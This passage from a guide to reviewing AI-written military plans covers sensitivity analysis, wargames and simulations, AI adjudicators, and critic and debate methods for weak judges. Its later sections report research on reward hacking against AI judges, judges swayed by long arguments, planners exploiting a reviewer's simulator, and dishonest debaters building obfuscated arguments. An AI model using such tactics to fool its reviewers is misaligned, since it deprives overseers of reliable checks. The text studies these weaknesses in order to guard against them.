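The plan falls short of 7,000 troops in nine futures. In all nine, the port is lost and the fighters provide less than full cover. Twelve futures meet both conditions, and the plan succeeds in only three of them. A civilian leader can understand these conditions without having seen the formula.

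The staff can then compare remedies. A second airfield that guaranteed at least 20 hours of cover would reduce the failures from nine to six. A second floating pier, adding 600 tonnes a day, would reduce them to two. Most people would probably have tried to solve the tanker problem with more airfields or tankers.

Nine failures in 32 futures does not mean the plan has a 28 percent chance of failing, because nobody has estimated how likely each future is. Somebody still has to decide whether losing the port is likely enough to justify the cost of another pier. The method lets the staff postpone that judgment until they know which conditions matter, and they may then need to estimate the likelihood of only one or two.

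Enthoven's office dealt similarly with uncertain estimates of Soviet missiles. McNamara approved an extra Minuteman missile factory that the Pentagon expected never to use, as insurance against a larger Soviet force. The factory cost much less than building the missiles.

### Where the staff needs military help

Most of the military judgement came before the arithmetic. The staff's advisers supplied the figure of 7,000 troops. If they are wrong and the city needs 9,000, the plan fails in 14 of the 32 futures, and still fails in six with the second pier. Work on consumption or air cover would not reveal the mistake.

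Building the model takes military knowledge too. The formula assumes that a tonne of fuel and a tonne of ammunition are interchangeable, that ships can unload at night, and that supplies reach the troops once they are ashore. An officer who has run a port would question all three. If the AI planner supplies both the model and the plan, the same mistake can be in both, and the analysis will then confirm the plan because they share that mistake.

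The ranges tested need just as much care. The staff tested consumption up to 140 kg. If soldiers in heavy fighting use 200 kg, the coalition can supply only 5,000 troops after losing the port, even with full air cover, so the simple description of when the plan fails is wrong. A staff should get its ranges from past operations or from officers who did not work on the plan.

The hardest part of testing assumptions is finding the ones that were left out. A computer can test every combination of 15 listed assumptions and still miss a sixteenth that isn't on the list. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept, eight of which appeared nowhere in it. They say that finding such unstated assumptions usually takes detailed knowledge of the organisation's plans.

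The staff needs help with particular questions, which is less help than it would need to write a plan. A retired logistician could check the formula in an afternoon.

### The bias towards what can be counted

Critics of this kind of analysis say it draws attention to whatever can be counted. Their standard example is McNamara's use of the body count in Vietnam. Gallitelli argues that the practice continued after McNamara, citing the writer Jon Krakauer, who says the Pentagon also tracked dead insurgents, completed operations and secured objectives in Iraq and Afghanistan. David Kilcullen, a specialist in counterinsurgency, objects that such figures don't measure whether the population supports the government or whether that government can govern.

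Accurate numbers can also mislead. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, when the United States and its allies supplied West Berlin by air during a Soviet blockade. Aircraft carried more than a million and a half tons of coal into the city. No logistician or fuel dealer would normally move coal by air, and an analyst who compared only the cost per ton would have rejected the plan. The magazine considers the airlift excellent value because it helped defeat the Soviet Union politically.

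Enthoven replies that Vietnam suffered from too little analysis. He told American Heritage that there was no serious interest in finding out which weapons and operations worked, to stop the ones that did not. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, did not think he needed that information, and Enthoven compares him to surgeons who would rather no one evaluated their operations.

Enthoven was defending his own profession, but his reply fits the body count quite well. The strategy depended on the assumption that enough losses would make the enemy give up, and counting bodies did not test that. A staff working through the strategy's assumptions would have had to write this one down and look for evidence, even if they could not quantify it.

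Vague assumptions are harder to test with the mathematical methods. A staff can set "the garrison surrenders when the port falls" to true, then to false, and see whether the plan works in both cases. To calculate a Sobol index, however, the staff has to give the surrender a probability. Even if that probability is a guess, the result will look as precise as one based on maintenance records. It is therefore safer to keep vague but decisive matters on the list of assumptions than to include them in a ranking by Sobol index.

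### Choices of priority

Some inputs to a plan, such as whether speed matters more than sparing the city, are choices with no true value to find. A fluent plan can hide that nobody has made the choice. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (War on the Rocks, February 2026), Christopher Denzel argues that this is the main danger of AI planning. Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models in their everyday work on a campaign plan.

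Denzel found that the models readily produce plans with evenly weighted objectives and complete lists of tasks. Such plans look balanced and are easy to defend, but a campaign usually has to favour one objective at the expense of others and accept particular risks. Denzel says he has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as if it were a decision. He thinks more data or better prompts would not help, because someone with authority has to set the priorities.

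Denzel's own command had duties in military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy. The models produced several tidy descriptions of its purpose, and each failed in a different place, usually by putting one role below another. Because new versions took almost no effort to produce, the planners could compare where they failed. They eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles. Denzel reports one headquarters' experience and no measurements, so it is hard to say how common the problem is, but he was using the tools in real planning.

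Sensitivity analysis can expose some hidden priorities. Suppose the planner scores the landing 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for sparing the city, and scores a blockade 3 and 9. With equal weights, the landing scores higher, 6.5 to 6. If speed counts for less than about 45 percent of the total, the blockade scores higher. The recommendation therefore depends on a weight that the planner may have set at 50 percent only because it had no other instructions.

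Denzel warns against using weighting schemes as a substitute for choosing, and would say the same of adjusting the weights. But the calculation at least shows the leader that there is a choice to make. The staff can also give the planner fewer resources and see what its plan gives up. For example, if the planner has only 18 tankers instead of 24 and keeps the landing on schedule by withdrawing the fighters that protect ships evacuating civilians, its plan puts speed ahead of those civilians' lives.

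## Replaying a plan in wargames and simulations

Replaying a plan means carrying it out on a map or in a computer simulation against an opponent, usually more than once, and recording what happens. A sensitivity analysis can show that the landing fails if the coalition loses both the port and the tankers. But somebody or something has to play the enemy to show whether an enemy would think of attacking both, or would find a weakness nobody had listed.

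### What a replay needs

Whoever sets up a replay has to settle five things:

| Part | What to decide | In the landing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | What is true when play begins | Where the enemy's missiles are, how many tankers can fly |
| Opponent | Who plays the enemy, and what they know and want | An officer who wins by destroying the cranes |
| Adjudication | How to decide what happens when moves meet | Dice and a table show whether a missile hits the port |
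| Repeated runs | How often to play, and what varies | 100 landings with different weather and luck |
| Record | What to write down | Every order and ruling, including rulings that someone later changed |

The people running the game must also decide whether the plan can change during play. If the planner may revise it, a good result may come more from the revisions than from the plan the staff has to approve. Running the plan exactly as written avoids this problem, but any flexibility must then already be in the plan, like the branch with the floating pier. A plan can therefore fail a strict replay even though competent commanders would have rescued it.

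In a human wargame, people play both sides, which is slow. A staff might play the whole landing only three times in a month. Three wins would prove little, because a plan that succeeds only 37 percent of the time wins three games in a row about one time in twenty. The players also remember the last game, so the next one isn't a fresh test. But people can surprise each other. A player may think of the drainage tunnel, and one defeat of that kind is reason enough to send the plan back, provided the umpires judged it properly.

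In a simulation, a program plays out the moves under fixed rules. It can run the landing thousands of times overnight, often enough to measure how often bad luck alone would ruin it. But the simulated enemy can do only what the program allows. If nobody put the tunnel into the model, it won't appear in any run. The two methods work well together, with people looking for dangerous enemy moves in a wargame and a simulation estimating how often each one succeeds.

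### One plan, three opponents

The closest published experiment to such a review comes from Zhengzhou University. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes plans for air strikes and replays them in a simulator called ACTS. One side sends bombers, escorted by fighters, to destroy a command centre. The other side has several layers of air defence. The battle takes place on a flat map and lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, so it resembles a single strike far more than a campaign.

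The simulator calculates the chance that a shot hits with a formula:

p = p₀ × (α + β × (1 − d/R))

Here p₀ is the weapon's basic chance of hitting, d is the distance to the target, R is the weapon's maximum range, and α and β are fixed shares that add up to 1. If p₀ is 80 percent and each share is one half, the weapon hits 80 percent of the time at point-blank range, 60 percent at half its maximum range, 40 percent at its maximum range, and never beyond that. Fighters that attack an air-defence unit make it shoot more slowly and less accurately for a while, which gives the bombers a chance to get past it.

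A plan in this system is a list of timed actions. The attacking side follows it exactly, because Huang and colleagues wanted to measure the plan itself, without any repairs during the run. They record how often the bombers destroy the command centre, the number of aircraft lost, the amount of ammunition used, and how far the aircraft stray from their planned routes. They combine these measures into one score and rank the plans by it.

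The score does not count harm to civilians or violations of the laws of war. This matters because *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts, and some small models designed for portable hardware recommended actions that broke the laws of war at rates approaching 70 percent. A civilian staff that cares about these harms and violations has to add them to the score.

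Huang and colleagues replayed the plans against three opponents:

- **No_Brain** is the baseline. The paper never defines it, but the name suggests that the air defences follow the simulator's built-in behaviour without a model directing them.
- **GLM-5** is a general-purpose language model that directs the defences.
- **The trained opponent** is a small language model, Qwen3-8B, that Huang and colleagues trained on recorded battles from the simulator. It predicts where the attacking aircraft will go, with extra weight on the bombers, and directs the defences accordingly.

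The table gives the percentage of runs in which plans from three other language models succeeded.

| Planner | Setting | Against No_Brain | Against GLM-5 | Against the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 6.67 | 66.67 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4.00 | 33.33 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 58.67 | 100.00 | 48.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 54.67 | 73.33 | 50.67 |
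| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53.33 | 53.33 | 44.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65.33 | 100.00 | 53.33 |

How a plan did in replay depended heavily on the opponent. Qwen's easy-setting plans won two times in three against GLM-5 but lost more than nine times in ten against either of the other opponents. Going by the names, most civilians would probably expect a leading language model to be a tougher opponent than No_Brain, but it was not tougher in any of the six comparisons.

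The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper's appendix reports 100 repetitions, which cannot produce a success rate of 66.67 percent. Most of the rates fit 75 runs. For Qwen's plans against GLM-5, the success rates and the average losses and shots are all multiples of one third, which suggests only three runs. If so, 66.67 percent means two wins out of three. A plan with a true success rate of 6.67 percent would win at least two of three runs only about one time in 80, so the gap is probably real, but its size is unreliable.

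The trained opponent also performed only modestly better than No_Brain. According to the abstract, it stopped 31.8 percent more attacks than a traditional rule-based opponent. Averaged over all eight settings in the main results, including two for plans written by GLM-5, it stopped 71.5 percent of attacks, compared with 66.2 percent for No_Brain.

A further test used seven plans from Huang and colleagues' own planner. Plan 3 did best against an opponent without a trained model, succeeding 84 percent of the time, but tied for last against the trained opponent, at 53.3 percent. Training could also make an opponent easier to beat. Plan 1 succeeded 62 percent of the time against the untrained opponent and 90 percent against one trained without the extra weight on bombers. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys fooled the latter opponent.

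They also compared the simulator's ranking of seven plans with rankings by human experts and a language model that had only read the plans. They conclude that reading cannot replace simulation. But the experts ranked the plans almost the same as the simulator did, disagreeing only about which of the top two was better. The language model did noticeably worse. For a civilian staff without such experts, this is a fairly good argument for simulation, because the simulator came close to expert judgement. However, the simulator ranked plan 7 last because concentrated fire stopped it, while a plan 7 had the highest success rate against the trained opponent in the earlier test. The paper does not say whether they are the same plan.

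### When umpires overrule the result

In May 1942, Japanese commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to play out their plan to seize Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the commander who had devised the plan, also served as chief umpire. The American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and a dice roll produced nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* sank but returned for a later game. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

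Writers often tell this as a story of arrogance. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* adds that the American player did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did and that the umpire ruled it impossible. The museum's curator, Rob Doane, is more doubtful. No records of the game survive, and the story about the hits comes from one participant, Mitsuo Fuchida, who got other important facts about the battle wrong. Ugaki may also have been right about the hits. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and missed every time, while dive bombers did the damage.

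If the story is true, the umpire may have corrected a bad hit count and still spoiled the test. Changing nine hits to three doesn't show what would happen if American aircraft reached the carriers first, the question that came up in the game. The umpires could have recorded both results and replayed the attack with dive bombers.

Much more evidence survives from Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million event that combined computer simulations with live troops and involved 13,500 people. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says the event was meant to assess whether a joint force could carry out a new concept called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, which represented a regional power in 2007.

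According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), Van Riper received an ultimatum, concluded that the Americans would attack, and struck first. He fired missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. In perhaps ten minutes he sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, had the ships refloated. Later, controllers forbade Van Riper to shoot at the transport aircraft bringing in American troops and made him place his air defences in the open.

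Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained secret until 2024. It says the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they had worked out the minimum number of ships the American side needed to continue. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to his forces. When the Americans could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. The American side also fired 67 more missile interceptors of one type than the Navy would have owned.

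Kernan defended these decisions at a Pentagon briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The live transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait for a simulated chemical attack to clear. He also argued that the sinking of the fleet was partly an artifact of the simulation. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the shore, so the simulation moved the virtual ships there too, well within the enemy's reach. Staff had also switched off the virtual ships' automatic defences, which kept firing at civilian traffic.

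This defence is partly reasonable. Thousands of soldiers had come to practise a landing, and ending the event when the fleet sank would have wasted their time. The loss of 19 ships is also weaker evidence than the story usually suggests if the ships were in the wrong place. But although Kernan denied that anyone had settled the outcome in advance, his own command's report later said that the opposing force's freedom was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". From that point, the event could still test radios and train staffs, but an American victory was no evidence that the concept worked.

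Civilians may never hear about such changes. Zenko describes an exercise a year earlier in which controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander never knew where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. A civilian who receives a report like that should ask for a list of every overruled result, with the reason for each.

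### The best score out of a thousand

An honest replay can still mislead a staff that uses it to choose among many plans, and an AI planner can easily produce 1,000 of them. Suppose each truly succeeds half the time, and the staff scores each plan on 100 simulated runs. Luck alone moves a score by about 5 percentage points, which is its standard deviation:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

The highest of 1,000 such scores will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The plan with that score will therefore appear to have about a 66 percent chance of success, and the staff would approve it although its real chance is 50 percent, the same as the others'.

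Real plans differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually better than average, but its score is still too high. If the plans' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best plan will score about 73 percent but actually succeed about 61 percent of the time. After choosing a plan, the staff should discard its score and run it again with new random numbers, which takes little computing. Running every plan 10,000 times would also nearly remove the problem, since the best of 1,000 equally good plans would then score only about 52 percent.

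New runs don't help if the simulator itself is wrong. Suppose it assumes that the enemy never attacks at night, and ten of the 1,000 plans happen to unload all their ships in the dark. Those ten succeed 90 percent of the time in the simulator but would succeed only 20 percent of the time in reality. The other 990 succeed half the time in both. A staff that chose at random would have a 1 percent chance of picking one of those ten, but a staff that chooses the plan with the highest score will almost certainly pick one. That plan will keep scoring about 90 percent however often the staff repeats the runs.

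The problem is worse if the planner has already used the reviewer's simulator to improve its plans. A planner that revises its plans to raise their scores will move towards unloading at night, and soon most of its 1,000 plans will depend on the same mistake. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Huang and colleagues suggest using their simulator's reports as feedback to improve their planner. That is a sensible way to develop a planner, but the staff would then need a different simulator to review its plans.

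Keeping the simulator secret is only a partial solution. If the staff returns each rejected plan with its score, a planner that can submit hundreds of revisions will gradually learn what scores well. The staff can reduce this by limiting the number of submissions, giving reasons instead of scores, and reserving a final test that it runs only once per plan.

### Wargames run by AI

Language models now play the enemy and judge the results in some wargames, which removes much of the labour that made human games slow. In the Army staff college exercise of November 2025, the AI agent adjudicated each turn in a report of 800 to 1,200 words. According to Small Wars Journal, each turn also included hundreds of random draws. These varied the luck, but they all started from the same enemy move and the same estimate of the odds. If the agent expects an enemy to fire 20 missiles when the enemy would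 fire 60, every draw repeats the mistake. The journal's claim that the draws made the nine turns equivalent to 900 played by hand is therefore too generous.

*Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes another trial at the college. Officers described each of their own side's actions to the AI adjudicator in detail, and its rulings consistently favoured their side. They then ran two agents in parallel and gave one only the main effort and the key tasks. That agent's results seemed much more realistic to them. The officers had no outside standard of realism, but the finding is worrying for anyone who reviews AI plans, which tend to be very detailed, because an AI judge might favour a plan for its length.

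The same trial shows what a quick rerun can do for a reviewer. The agent ruled that a battalion of three companies would keep 75 percent of its strength against more than five enemy companies. The officers thought this too optimistic. The agent explained that it had counted on full air and artillery support, which the officers had, without noticing, assumed would be weak. They ran the turn again with different levels of support:

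| Artillery | Close air support | Strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 75% |
| Full | Weak | 70% |
| Weak | Full | 65% |
| Weak | Weak | 55% |

The officers say this proved the agent's logic sound, but it shows only that the agent applied its tables consistently, not that the tables are right. Still, a civilian could have asked for those three extra runs, which exposed an assumption that trained officers had missed.

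*From Strategy to Code* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, reports that when AI played a complete wargame alone, it produced a coherent story but its play had "critical procedural failures". Adding people helped only partly, but performance improved significantly when the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format. A reader who saw only the story of the AI-only game might well have believed it, so a staff needs to check the moves in a replay against the rules and not judge it by its narrative.

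The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *GenWar Sim* takes another approach, connecting language models to AFSIM, an existing military simulation framework that handles the physics. The user describes a course of action in plain English, a language model converts it into AFSIM's inputs, and AFSIM calculates the results. The laboratory says that even novices can use it. Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) reports that AI agents can also play staff advisers or enemy leaders. NextGenDefense reports that the laboratory is adapting its tools for classified networks.

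This could let a civilian staff replay plans on its own, without a team of programmers, but it also adds a step where errors can enter. If the language model turns "fighters protect the ships for 12 hours a day" into continuous protection, a user who can't read the simulator's inputs won't notice the error. Someone who can read them should compare them with the plan before the first run.

It is unclear how well AI opponents can surprise people. Margo Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a language model that copied human decision-making would not capture how odd people are. Contests between people and AI would help settle this. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US Marines and other troops to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier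 strike groups. If the AI beats good players with moves they hadn't considered, it will be a more useful opponent for reviewing plans than Cohen expects.

### How much depends on the judge

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much an AI adjudicator alone can change a game, using 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only how the adjudicator set the target.

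In one case the player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to choose its own target, set it at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Epstein then had the same models judge the same actions again. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Who sets the target | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
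|---|---|---|
| The rulebook, with adjustments by the model | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The model alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other made a further difference of only about 3 points, which is too small to be sure of with nine games. The amount of freedom the judge had therefore mattered more than which model was judging.

A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. Such changes wouldn't cancel out in a landing. If the coalition fails to take the port but unexpectedly captures a lighthouse, it has the same number of successes but no way to supply its main force.

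Epstein also counted how many rulings each of the exercise's conclusions depended on. One conclusion depended on 15, and the number of games supporting it changed every time a model judged the games again. Another depended on 190 and held in all nine games in every run but one, where it held in eight. A staff can do the same count for a plan. If the landing's success depends on one ruling about the cranes, the staff should ask engineers who know the port instead of relying on a ruling that may change the next time the plan is judged.

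There was little sign in the models' rulings that they were unreliable, and none of the 1,511 rulings by panel members expressed uncertainty. Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so the experiment shows only how stable they were. Stable rulings can still be wrong, just as a rulebook with an error gives the same wrong answer every time.

### What a civilian staff has to control

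A replay is independent if neither the planner nor anyone who wants the plan approved could have influenced the result. Civilians have to control who builds the simulator and who plays the enemy, but they don't have to do either themselves.

The staff checking the plan should choose the opponents, include at least two different kinds, and tell them to play to win. Giving a human opponent the plan in advance makes the test harsher than war, but exposes weaknesses sooner. Nobody from the planner's organisation should be able to forbid a move. If live troops or a timetable make a move impractical, as with Van Riper's chemical weapons, the staff can have it played separately in a simulation.

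The staff should approve the rules of adjudication before play starts. Umpires may still need to correct an absurd result, but they must record the original ruling next to the new one. If the judge is an AI, the staff can ask for what Epstein calls an adjudication statement, which covers how much freedom the judge had, the exact model used, how often it reversed itself, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on.

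The planner must not have trained on the simulator the staff uses for its final test. The simulator's starting state should also come from a source other than the planner, or both may place the enemy's missiles in the wrong spot. These precautions don't make the simulator accurate. One way to check its accuracy is to replay past battles that its builders did not use to tune it. Good records of high-level bombing against moving ships would have let the umpires aboard the *Yamato* correct the odds before anyone rolled the dice.

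Finally, the staff needs the full log, including the random numbers, so that an outside expert can repeat any run. Getting all this may be hard when the armed forces own the simulator and employ the umpires. A staff that can get only one concession should probably ask to choose the opponent, because in Huang and colleagues' experiment, changing the opponent was enough to make losing plans appear to win.

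## Using other AI systems to check a plan

A civilian staff can ask other AI systems what is wrong with a plan before arranging a replay, which needs a simulator, umpires and somebody to play the enemy. The simplest arrangement is a critic, which lists flaws for the staff to look into. In a debate, two systems argue opposite sides and the staff decides which is right. In a chain, a system the staff trusts checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and so on until the last one checks the planner.

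These methods all assume that judging is easier than producing, but they leave the staff less to judge. Someone who can't assess a whole landing plan may still be able to assess one objection to it.

### A critic that lists flaws

Suppose a critic reads the landing plan and reports that the planner counts the floating pier's 600 tonnes from day 5, although in the engineers' annex the pier isn't fully assembled until day 8. The staff had not compared the two pages, but anyone can now do so to check the critic's report.

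By 2022, Leike's team at OpenAI was using AI models as critics. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that people who had a model's critiques found 50 percent more flaws than they would have alone. Leike calls this surprisingly strong because the task was not hard for people and the model was not superhuman at it, though he wonders whether the human checkers had been careless. His team also measured the gap between the flaws models could detect and the flaws they mentioned. The gap was small, but it did not shrink as the models grew.

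Critics can also invent problems, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested whether a critic can still help a judge weaker than itself. In each trial a strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. For comparison, the same judges also decided with only the proposer's defense of its answer.

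The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The score weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Most of the gain came from fewer false approvals. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections stayed about the same.

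In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked less after receiving a critique, and tended to summarise the disagreement without testing it. A staff can easily do the same by writing "the critic has concerns about the pier" in a memo without opening the engineers' annex. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. They also found that further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique, so a staff with one hour should probably get one critique and spend the hour checking it.

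A critic may matter more if the planner learns from its reviewers' verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer. The judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. When they added a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with an answer key. The gain was modest, but accuracy also held up after the peak. This matters because a staff with no answer key for war plans would not know when to stop training.

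Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the objections grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. They set limits of up to 150 words, which is enough to point out the pier's date but might be too little to explain why a feint will not work.

### How a debate works

The critic's objection may be wrong, and the staff may be unable to tell. Debate lets another system answer it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI safety via debate* says that only experiments can establish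 whether this is true in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of an argument about whether to go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. An argument about the landing could work the same way. One system, the defender, recommends approving the plan. Another, the challenger, replies that if the coalition loses both the port and the tankers, it can supply only 5,000 troops, and it needs 7,000. The staff confirms the arithmetic and is inclined to reject the plan. The defender then produces a letter in which a second country offers its airfield to the tankers, and the staff leans back towards approval. The challenger answers that the runway there is 1,800 metres long and that a loaded tanker needs 2,400. The staff looks up both numbers. If the defender has no answer, the challenger wins and the plan goes back to the planner.

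The staff did not need to understand aerial refuelling, but it changed its mind after every statement. Because judges can be swayed like this, Irving and colleagues would let the debate continue until one side has no reply, even if the judge already feels sure. Under their rules, a debater also loses if it abandons its argument for another one. The defender would have won if the challenger had switched from the tankers to the size of the garrison. This rule keeps debates short, but the staff hears about only one possible weakness. The debate is therefore good evidence about the whole plan only if the challenger was able to pick the most serious weakness.

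A debate can also reduce a large calculation to one small check. Suppose the defender gives a total tonnage for 1,024 shipments and the challenger says it is wrong. The defender must then give separate totals for the first 512 shipments and the last 512. If the overall total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too. The challenger picks a wrong half, the defender splits it again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single shipment. The staff can then settle who was right by reading that shipment's cargo list.

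Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any PSPACE question by watching a debate between perfect players. One such question is whether a plan holds up against every possible enemy reply. If a perfect challenger could find no winning reply to the landing, none would exist. Real AI systems miss things, so their failure to find a winning reply is weaker evidence that the plan holds up.

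Debate also needs facts that the judge can inspect. As Irving and colleagues put it, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. The staff can look up the length of a runway, but not whether the enemy commander will order the cranes destroyed. A debate about the commander's decision may end with two forecasts and no way for the judge to choose between them.

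"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing systems chose the pixels.

### How well weak judges do

Early experiments with people and written questions gave less clear results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help human judges answer questions about a text, though longer debates did better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate worked better than advice from a single expert when debaters could quote from a source that the judge had only limited access to. Experiments in 2024 found a similar benefit with AI debaters, but it shrank when the judges could see all the information themselves. Some of debate's value therefore came from showing judges hidden evidence. Debate could still help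 a civilian staff, which has access to a plan's annexes but no time to read thousands of pages.

In many of these experiments, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An AI planner will be right much more often, and its reviewers will know that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is close to a very short debate.

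Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. That improvement is useful for reviewing plans. When nearly all of a planner's plans are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is almost always right but misses every flawed one, so the staff should count false approvals and false rejections separately.

In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and half had a research guide that the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. People working with the chatbot may have done well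 mainly because they answered the questions they knew and accepted its answers to the rest. A civilian who knows nothing about landings can only accept the chatbot's answers.

The largest recent test with human judges had more encouraging results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and asked them about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of at most 100 words each.

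| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate probably did improve people's accuracy, but only to 57.6 percent, when guessing would give 50. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and a group that size would score at least that high by guessing about one time in eleven. People who heard a single adviser instead went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The AI judges started out far more accurate than the people, but only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, and the small Gemma model lost its entire initial advantage over guessing.

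Carro and colleagues also tried combining the human judges' answers. Majority voting in small groups raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3 percent. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing. A staff that uses debate should therefore have several people judge it and record their votes before they talk to each other.

None of these experiments used military plans. The answers were already known, which is what made it possible to score the judges.

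### When nobody can find the faulty step

In the argument about 1,024 shipments, the challenger knew which half of the total was false. But sometimes a debater knows that a conclusion is wrong and cannot say where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often create them in their experiments with physics questions.

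In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, a reliable test has shown that a very large number is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, which may take impossibly long. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. They had more trouble with the physics arguments, which looked much like the long arguments that an honest debater needed.

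A war plan could easily rest on an argument of this kind, even if nobody meant to deceive. Suppose a planner justifies the landing with 500 claims that must all be true, and says that each is 99.99 percent certain. The whole argument then has a 95 percent chance of holding. An experienced challenger thinks each claim is only 99.5 percent certain, which lowers that chance to 8 percent. No reviewer can look at a single claim and tell whether it is 99.99 or 99.5 percent certain. If exactly one of the 500 is false, checking 20 at random gives a 4 percent chance of finding it.

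The staff would then have to choose between a detailed argument and somebody's sense that it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident of things they could not prove step by step to a layperson. An admiral might be right to distrust a planned landing and still lose a debate about it.

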